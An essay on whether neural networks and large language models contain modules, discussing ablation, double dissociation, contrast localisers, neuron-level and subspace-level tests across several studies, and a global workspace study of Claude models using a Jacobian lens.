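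Some of the evidence for this comes from how researchers choose and label features. They name features with words they already have and pay most attention to the ones that are easy to name. Cammarata's V-shape neuron was easy to misread because few people would sort the world into pointed things and everything else. By Boyd's or Khalidi's standards, the grouping's unfamiliarity is no reason to call it less real.

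A feature can also predict well because of something other than the objects themselves, such as the words people use for them. In one of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues examined, a general feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, and another grouped angels with birds, probably because both have wings. Both features came from CLIP, an image model trained on pictures paired with text, and the word "pool" appears with both water and billiards. The pool grouping is useful for predicting captions, but facts about swimming pools, such as their need for chlorine, don't carry over to billiard tables. A researcher could test whether a strange grouping reflects the things in the pictures or only the words people use for them by looking for the same feature in a model trained on pictures alone.

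## Testing for modules by disabling neurons

Whether Llama's 28 addition neurons form a module depends on how well the model performs other tasks when they are disabled. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about patients with brain injuries, and they have found several ways this reasoning can go wrong. The answer also depends on whether "module" is used in its strict or weaker sense.

### What Fodor meant by a module

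The strict sense comes from Jerry Fodor's 1983 book, which lists nine marks of a module, all described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). A module deals with a restricted domain, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. It works automatically and quickly, usually within half a second, and its outputs are fairly simple. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. A module has its own circuitry in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic timetable. The remaining mark, which Fodor considered more or less essential, is informational encapsulation, which means that the module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even after you have measured them,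 because your visual system doesn't use your knowledge that they are equal.

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but that reasoning was not. Anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe next, so a system that settles beliefs can't be cut off from the rest of the mind.

Later writers weakened the definition. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, dropped encapsulation and several other features but kept the requirement that damage can disable a module while other systems keep working. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) treat functional specialisation as central, so they count any mechanism specialised for a particular job as a module.

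Studies that disable parts of a neural network test for modules in this weaker sense. Some of Fodor's marks mean little for a language model. All its processing is automatic, for example, because every layer runs on every token. Encapsulation is a meaningful property for a model, but disabling neurons doesn't measure it. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so the design doesn't stop any group of neurons from using the results of earlier layers. Training might still produce neurons that ignore most of that information. A researcher could check by having the model add 6 and 8 after paragraphs on different topics and seeing whether the addition neurons respond differently. Until someone runs a similar test for reasoning, evidence of specialised reasoning neurons doesn't contradict Fodor, who denied only that reasoning is modular in the strict sense.

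### Single and double dissociations

Suppose that ablating a set of neurons lowers a model's accuracy on multiplication by 30 percentage points and on spelling by 2. This result is called a single dissociation. The neurons might be specialized for multiplication, but multiplication might also just be harder, so that almost any damage would affect it first. Someone with a bad headache may fail at long division and still spell well. One way to rule out difficulty is to ablate random sets of the same size, and another is to look for a second set whose ablation lowers accuracy on spelling much more than on multiplication.

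| Neurons ablated | Drop in accuracy on multiplication | Drop in accuracy on spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 points | 2 points |
| Set B | 3 points | 25 points |

The two rows together form a double dissociation. If multiplication were just more fragile than spelling, ablating set B should also have harmed multiplication more. The 30 and the 3 are in the same column and come from the same task, so a difference in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the gap between them.

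### Double dissociations without modules

Many psychologists took a double dissociation as nearly conclusive evidence for two modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced one in a simulated network that had no such modules. *Commentary on Thomas*, by McClelland and Lupyan, explains how the dissociation arose. The network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning through feed-forward connections, which carry activity in one direction, and recurrent connections, which feed it back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mostly affected abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mostly affected concrete words. Someone who saw only the test scores would have inferred one module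 for each kind of word, although both kinds used both sets of connections.

The network did have two different parts, and the double dissociation correctly showed that they contributed different things. But it would have been a mistake to name each part after the words on which the network's performance fell most when that part was damaged.

A double dissociation can also come from selecting the most striking cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) argues that some apparent double dissociations are only the two tails of a bell curve. If a network with a single mechanism is randomly damaged 1,000 times, one task will sometimes be impaired more than the other by chance. If the difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 points, it will exceed 10 points about 23 times in each direction. A researcher who publishes one case from each tail will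 appear to have found a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists face this problem because they depend on the patients who happen to come to them. Someone studying an artificial network can avoid it by choosing the neurons with a fixed rule and reporting every result.

A third problem appeared when Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's individual weights. They chose weights because two operations can use the same neurons but different weights. After training a network, they froze it and trained a mask, which specified the weights to keep. The training rewarded good performance on one task and penalised every weight that was kept, so the remaining weights were roughly the ones the task needed. They then inverted the mask to remove exactly those weights.

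In one experiment the network had to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. It could have used a single adder for both. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum reduced accuracy on it to 2% and left accuracy on the first at 99%. This is a nearly perfect double dissociation, even though both sets of weights do addition.

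Csordás and colleagues think the network learned addition twice because the weights that move numbers also transform them, which makes it hard to bring numbers from different places to one adder. When they trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two tasks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Across the experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. In *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, Zerilli makes a related argument about the brain, that redundancy explains dissociations better than traditional modules do.

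For reasons like these, Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot in general reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers should weigh each case alongside other evidence. For a neural network, that evidence should include how the researchers chose which neurons to disable and what the tasks had in common besides the ability being studied.

### A localiser borrowed from brain scanning

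Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences with its responses to lists of made-up words. This comparison is called a localiser. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison in language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 items long, and selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences.

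Ablating these units clearly lowered ten models' scores on tests of grammar and other language skills, even when the ablated units were only 0.125% of a model's total. Mistral-7B normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but with these units ablated it mostly repeated the word "fool". Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units left the sentence intact.

The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding thought by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Only three of ten models showed specialised units for demanding thought, and only four did for theory of mind.

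In a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The results were more discouraging. Ablating the units that the localiser ranked highest did not harm performance significantly more than ablating random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics test, ablating the least active units did the most harm. The units found using arithmetic also mattered more for theory of mind than the units found using stories about beliefs.

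One explanation is that a localiser tests for coactivation but not for functional role, which is Freiesleben's second condition. It can also miss a unit whose activation hardly changes between the two sets of stories but which is necessary for both. The choice of units may also be part of the explanation. Both teams recorded the output of each layer, so their units were positions in the residual stream, which are less likely than neurons to have functions of their own.

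Localisers may work better for narrower abilities. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues identified the units in seven models that responded most to each of 67 features of English syntax, and found that these units did support the models' performance.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how active they were. They studied six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network in the human brain.

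- Language (8 tasks) included agreement between subject and verb, and plurals of invented words.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks) covered arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks) included whether an object floats and whether it will break when dropped.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks) included what someone feels, wants or believes.

Each task consisted of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" is followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". A task counted for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of pairs. The rate expected from guessing is 25%.

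The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, far too many to ablate one at a time for every task. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and that raising it by 1 would raise the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.4. The activations differ by 1.5, so the neuron's attribution is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A neuron whose activation differs by 3 but has no influence on the verb has an attribution of zero. The method is an approximation because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, and the difference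 between the activations may be large.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons that two tasks shared by the number that belonged to either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 1,500 neurons per task, that means about 343 shared neurons within a domain and 87 across domains. So even tasks in the same domain shared, on average, less than a quarter of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains still shared far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%.

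They then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model performed a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the second task's problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference appeared in each of the six models.

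| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on its own tasks from its own neurons | Drop on other domains' tasks from its neurons | Drop on its tasks from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
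| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

The evidence for modules is strongest for language and formal reasoning. Disrupting the neurons for either domain greatly impairs performance on that domain's tasks and has little effect on other tasks. Disrupting neurons from other domains hardly affects performance on language or formal reasoning tasks. For social reasoning, the differences in the ablation results were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a social module is mainly overlap.

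The average drop of 25.9 points also depends heavily on the formal reasoning domain, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 pairs within domains. Nine of those tasks are closely related kinds of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points.

### Threshold and method of ablation

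The choice of the top 0.1% could have produced the result, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. The overlaps in this table are averages over the six models, but the drops in accuracy are for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Drop within domains | Drop across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
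| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The difference between domains appears at every threshold but shrinks as the sets grow. This is partly because larger sets overlap more by chance, but the ablations show that it is also partly due to the model itself. Disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons mostly damages one domain, and the model still gets most of that domain's problems right. More than doubling the damage requires disrupting 5% of the neurons, and the other domains then lose nearly 17 points as well. Each ability seems to rely on a small set of neurons that are mostly specific to it and a much larger set that it shares with other abilities.

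The method of ablation matters more than the paper's main figures suggest. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation in Qwen2.5-32B. This did much less damage, though still more within domains than across them. For physical reasoning, the drop within the domain was 14.9 points with misleading values, 3.7 with zeros and 1.8 with averages. For formal reasoning, the drops were 32.9, 6.2 and 8.0 points. So the selected neurons influence the answer, but the model can do most of the reasoning without them. That makes them unlike a module whose loss removes an ability, although they might be part of a larger module. That module might also lie in a subspace spread over many neurons, which selecting individual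 neurons could miss.

### Shared words and borrowed domains

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials, so the neurons might respond to the topic rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks automatically, first by neuron overlap and then by four measures of how similar the prompts were. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of the prompts, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and the model's own initial representations of the words scored 0.04. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for each kind of similarity, though the link was weakest when they accounted for sentence meaning.

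Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model with 124 million parameters. It solved both versions of 77% of the language problems, but only 3–9% of those in the other three domains. Its neurons formed a separate group for language but no clearly separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues argue that GPT-2 encodes the meanings of social and physical words, so if topic alone produced the groups, those groups should have appeared in GPT-2 too.

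This control is less decisive than it seems, because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer highest for both versions of a reasoning problem, which left little difference for attribution patching to trace. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models. A closer comparison would use copies of one large model saved during training, before and after it learned to solve the problems.

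The controls also don't account for similarities between answers. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to choose its output, but they compared only the wording of the prompts. Two arithmetic tasks might share neurons partly because both end in a number. Csordás and colleagues' finding that sharing follows inputs and outputs is a reason to take this seriously. But arithmetic problems in digits and in words drew on the same neurons, which suggests that the form of the answer isn't the whole explanation. Comparing tasks from different domains that both end in "yes" or "no" would help show how much the answer's form contributes.

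The domains come from neuroscience, but many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned some tasks to domains according to what a brain network does in general. The automatic grouping is a partial check because it did not use the domain labels. But it was set to find four groups, and the tasks within a domain often had the same design. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two solved examples.

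A more demanding test would use tasks that the brain groups in surprising ways, such as the stories about outdated photographs. These resemble stories about false beliefs, since both involve something that misrepresents the world, but they activate the theory of mind network less in people. If a model used different neurons for the two kinds of story, that would be better evidence that it resembles the brain than if it used separate neurons for arithmetic and emotions.

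### Comparing models with brains

Han and colleagues found that tasks group together in similar ways in models and brains. But the brain's networks occupy physically identifiable regions, whereas the models' neurons for all four domains lie mixed together in the middle and late layers. Only the language neurons are also common in the early layers.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) report an apparently contrary result in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They linked skills to the architectural components of three Llama models and found groups of components that did not match recognised cognitive functions. Training only the components associated with a skill gave no clear advantage over training a random selection of the same size. If neurons for different domains sit side by side in the same layers, the study could easily have missed the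 separation because it examined larger components.

The two accounts of language are harder to compare. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units, by contrast, can't understand a question and so can't do any task that depends on words. Yet when Han and colleagues disrupted language neurons, accuracy in the other domains fell by less than half a point. In one example, they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero and asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car. It made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right.

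The teams looked for different kinds of neurons. Comparing sentences with non-words finds the neurons a model needs to read at all, while comparing "key" with "keys" finds neurons that help it choose between two grammatical forms. A model can answer a physics question even if it chooses the wrong form. Han and colleagues' result therefore shows that some grammatical processing is separable from reasoning, but not that a model can reason without the neurons it uses to understand the question.

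Han and colleagues also use their results to explain why modules arise. Neural activity uses a lot of the brain's energy, and having a separate small set of neurons for each kind of task could save some of it. Training doesn't penalise language models for having many active neurons, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Han and colleagues suggest that keeping tasks apart may instead prevent them from interfering with one another, both while the system works and while it learns. Their experiments did not vary the amount of interference, so this remains a hypothesis.

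They compare the similarity between brains and models to the similarity between the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different places and in different ways. A model could pick up some of its divisions from how human writing is organised rather than arrive at them independently.

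## Testing for organisation that single neurons do not show

Han and colleagues looked for separate abilities in separate sets of neurons. But two functions can be separable even when they share all their neurons, for example in a layer of two neurons.

Suppose the layer stores two quantities, a and b. Neuron 1's activation is a + b and neuron 2's is a − b. Later layers recover a as half the sum of the two activations and b as half their difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are (4, 2). Disabling neuron 1 leaves (0, 2), so the later layers compute 1 for a and −1 for b, which are both wrong. Disabling neuron 2 also makes both values wrong. But a has its own direction, with the weights (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (1, −1). The later layers then compute 0 for a and still compute 1 for b. Removing the direction for b leaves (3, 3), which eliminates b and leaves a unchanged.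 Removing each direction in turn therefore shows a perfect double dissociation that disabling each neuron does not.

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of the things a task involves. Researchers have often taken mixed selectivity as a sign that a network isn't modular. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, object that a network's functions may be separable even if no single neuron specialises.

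### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues test for separable functions by converting a layer's list of activations into a new list of the same length. They divide the new list into one block for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. To disable a function, they set its block to zero, convert the list back into activations and let the network continue.

The strictest version of the test only allows reordering the neurons, so each block consists of whole neurons. A looser version allows any rotation of the space, so it would find the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the example. The loosest allows any reversible linear map, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

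The loosest version matters when the directions for two functions are not perpendicular. Suppose neuron 1 carries a + b and neuron 2 carries b, with a = 3 and b = 1, so the activations are (4, 1). Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and b is still 1. In a rotation, the other direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves (4, 0), and subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 now gives 4 for a instead of 3. No rotation lets each quantity be removed without changing the other. A linear map can use "neuron 1 minus neuron 2" and "neuron 2" as its new coordinates. Their values are 3 and 1, and either can be set to zero without affecting the other.

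Saha and colleagues fitted these maps to small recurrent networks, in which the activity at one moment feeds into the next. They trained each map together with two simple readouts, one to perform task A from its own block and one to perform task B from the other block. For reordering, they either ranked the neurons by how much more their activity varied in one task than in the other, or trained a table of fractional assignments and then rounded it to whole neurons. For rotations, they trained the inputs to a formula that always produces a rotation. They started each linear map from a trained rotation and penalised a high condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that a map stretches any direction.

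They then disabled each block in turn on 500 new trials per task and calculated a dissociation index:

index = smaller of the two on-target drops in accuracy − larger of the two off-target drops

A negative result counts as zero. In one experiment, for example, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue that told them which to report.

| Part disabled | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
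|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The on-target drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the off-target drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. Reducing the network to guessing on one task while leaving the other intact would give only 0.37, because guessing is right half the time. Indices are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different guessing rates. However, the last row shows that both tasks need something outside their own subspaces, so the subspaces are separable parts of a system with a good deal of shared machinery.

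### Recurrent networks

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks that Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had used in 2019. They concentrated on two that have little in common. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied more than three times as much in one of the two tasks as in the other. Only 30% did in the tanh networks, which agrees with the finding that led Yang and colleagues to conclude that tanh networks had no modules.

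| Transformation | Index in softplus networks | Index in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (neurons ranked by task) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks pass every version of the test. In the tanh networks, disabling the neurons that looked specialised for a task harmed the other tasks at least as much as that one, and a trained search for a better set of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. A random response on these tasks would be right about 20% of the time, so reducing the network to guessing on one task alone would give an index between 0.75 and 0.8. Rotating the space revealed a separation in the tanh networks, though a less clean one than in the softplus networks.

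The networks that judged motion and colour also used tanh, and even rotation failed to separate the two functions in them. The index stayed near zero for every subspace size. Only the linear map separated the functions, using about 15 dimensions for each.

Results from the same networks show that a probe can find a direction that predicts a quantity well but that the network can do without. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted motion and the one that best predicted colour. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation respectively, and they were almost perpendicular. Yet removing either of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

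### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For larger models, Saha and colleagues asked whether an image's content is separable from its style, and whether a sentence's grammar is separable from its meaning. They had no task accuracy to train on, so they used pairs of examples. In one block, a photograph had to lie close to the same scene in a different style, and in the other block it had to lie close to different scenes in the same style.

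They tested the maps on 10,000 new images that combined 100 scenes with 100 styles, so each image shared its scene with 99 others and its style with another 99. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and compared them. The results for one image model, Swin-Base, were as follows.

| Transformation | Same-style neighbours: style subspace ÷ content subspace | Same-scene neighbours: content subspace ÷ style subspace |
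|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models gave similar results. The ResNets, an older family, did not: their ratios stayed below 1.5 whatever the transformation.

In the language models, GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, the researchers searched for either a sentence's paraphrase or a sentence with the same grammatical pattern but different words. In GPT-2 XL, reordering did not separate meaning from grammar. After a linear map, the meaning subspace ranked the grammatical match first only about 5% as often as the grammar subspace did, and the grammar subspace ranked the paraphrase first about 21% as often as the meaning subspace did. The result for meaning is less surprising because, as the researchers acknowledge, paraphrases tend to share words, whereas the sentences with the same grammar had almost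 no words in common.

The paper's abstract describes the results for image and language models as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measure only retrieval. They show that each subspace carries more of one kind of information, which is a form of Freiesleben's coactivation. Nobody disabled the content subspace to test whether a classifier would stop recognising objects but still be able to judge textures, and we can't assume it would, given the results for the motion and colour directions.

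### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

A linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it may create the separation it is used to find. This is partly true for retrieval, because if one weighted sum of the activations gives one content and a different weighted sum gives another, some linear map always assigns each sum its own coordinate. Without a limit on the map, finding separate coordinates for two contents shows little more than that both can be read from the activations and that they differ.

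The limit on stretching rules out the most artificial cases. In a layer of two neurons, the condition number needed to separate two weighted sums depends on the angle between them. It is 1 if they are perpendicular, 2.4 at 45 degrees, and about 115 at one degree. Some of the maps for image models had condition numbers of around 10,000, which would be enough to separate two sums a hundredth of a degree apart, so a limit that loose excludes very little. Maps with much lower condition numbers also separated content from style. Rotations, which don't stretch the space at all, did so to a lesser degree.

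Ablation in the recurrent networks is a harder test to pass by accident, because it does not use the researchers' readouts and the network itself must still perform the spared task correctly with the altered activity. Testing on new trials also helps rule out a map that fits only its training data.

Saha and colleagues also ran several controls. In this set of tests, trained maps in the motion and colour networks had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. These controls are weaker than they look, because a random map has almost no chance of picking out the right 15 dimensions out of 256, and shuffled answers contain nothing to learn.

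The most convincing control uses real tasks that overlap. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli shown either together or separated by a delay. The delayed task needs everything the simpler one does, plus memory. With the same method and the most favourable settings, the index was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. In another pair, both tasks involved the same comparison, but one also required the network to ignore some of its input. The index was again 0.05 or less. So a linear map does not separate every pair of tasks that a network can perform, and it separates overlapping tasks poorly, as one would expect.

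### Why some networks have specialised neurons

These results are compatible with the 46-task study, which found largely separate neurons for language and formal reasoning, because the tests are nested. Reordering is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of a linear map, so functions that have their own neurons also have their own subspaces. Functions can also have their own subspaces without having their own neurons, so failing to find specialised neurons leaves open whether the functions are separate.

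The choice of units also matters. Han and colleagues examined neurons directly after the activation function, which acts on each one separately. Saha and colleagues averaged the output of a whole layer near the end of a language model over the sentence. That output consists of coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons, so the failure of reordering in GPT-2 XL doesn't show whether its neurons specialise.

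The difference between softplus and tanh supports the same conclusion. Softplus treats positive and negative numbers very differently, which makes a network more likely to line its functions up with individual neurons. Tanh treats them alike and barely changes small numbers, so a rotated version of the network could often compute much the same thing. This explanation is likely, but Saha and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, most current language models should be closer to the softplus networks, because their neurons also treat positive and negative inputs differently.

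### One channel for many specialists

If a network consisted only of separate parts, it would have trouble with any task that needed several of them in a new combination. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes how the brain might solve this problem. Many specialised processes, such as those for vision or movement, run in parallel, mostly without exchanging information. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. A person can then talk about that information, reason with it or use it for other tasks as needed. According to the theory, this availability makes the information conscious.

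Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory for the brain, with long-range neurons as the workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe two of its signatures. One is limited capacity, which is why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The other is ignition. As a stimulus gets stronger, activity in the workspace jumps rather than rising steadily. The jump comes about a quarter of a second after the stimulus, when a brief local response becomes a sustained one across much of the brain.

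In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study that looked for something similar in its Claude models. The study tests whether some of a model's representations perform the functions that the theory assigns to the workspace. It takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

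The researchers began with reportability, because psychologists usually treat what people can report as what they are conscious of. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one token would alter the final layer at that token and every later one. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the average by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging matters because a direction might lead to "spider" in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

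The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of how much a small change in each input changes each output. At any point in a text, only about 25 token directions are noticeably active. The J-space is the set of all activity patterns that can be made by adding together a few token directions in positive amounts. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer.

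The J-space is not a subspace. There are more token directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and in the middle layers they spread over most of it. The J-space is distinguished by having few of these directions active at once, so none of the transformations that Saha and colleagues used could give it a separate block.

### Swapping one thought for another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time.

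Swapping the intermediate idea, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the idea to work out the answer, and that the swap did not change the answer directly through a little of the answer 8 contained in the "spider" direction.

To test whether other directions worked as well, Gurnee and colleagues found the activity for each intermediate idea without using the lens and divided it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space activity at its original values, so that later layers could not copy the idea back into it, the success rate fell to 6%.

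Broadcasting requires that many processes can use the same item. The researchers therefore made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the correct new answer rank first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space.

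### Which tasks need the J-space?

The theory also predicts that routine processing can happen without the workspace. The researchers tested this by giving the model the same kind of passage with different instructions. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". For a passage with fixed-width lines, they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

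| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the passage with lines of the same width | Breaks in the usual place | Breaks in the usual place |

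The results held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. While the model was only breaking lines, the lens showed almost no numbers, even though the model was tracking the count on the curve described earlier. Numbers appeared in the J-space once a question required them.

In neuropsychology this would count as a single dissociation, which leaves open that the affected tasks might simply be harder. That is unlikely here, because naming the language of a passage is no harder than continuing it and requires the same information.

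Task difficulty is a more serious problem in a broader experiment. The researchers removed the ten most active token directions at every position and tested the model on 14 tasks. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and pick the odd one out. It did much worse at translation, analogies and questions that required an unstated step. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

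This list doesn't divide neatly into automatic and deliberate tasks. Picking the odd one out takes people some thought, and a fluent speaker may translate a simple sentence without thinking. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. But then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true of any model by definition, so it would no longer be a finding. The claim is only worth testing if researchers classify the tasks before checking which ones need the J-space.

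### How much of the theory fits?

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues assess the match with global workspace theory in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited. They separate three claims. The first is that a model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. The third is that the stream has the structure the theory describes, with specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcasting to every module, and current contents that influence what enters next. They find strong evidence for a privileged set, suggestive evidence for a stream, and less for the full structure. The collection also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the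 findings on an open model.

The evidence for limited capacity is fairly good. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. The J-space was apparently holding the category, with its members as a by-product. However, the lens can only detect ideas named by a single token, so Butlin and colleagues warn that the true capacity may be larger.

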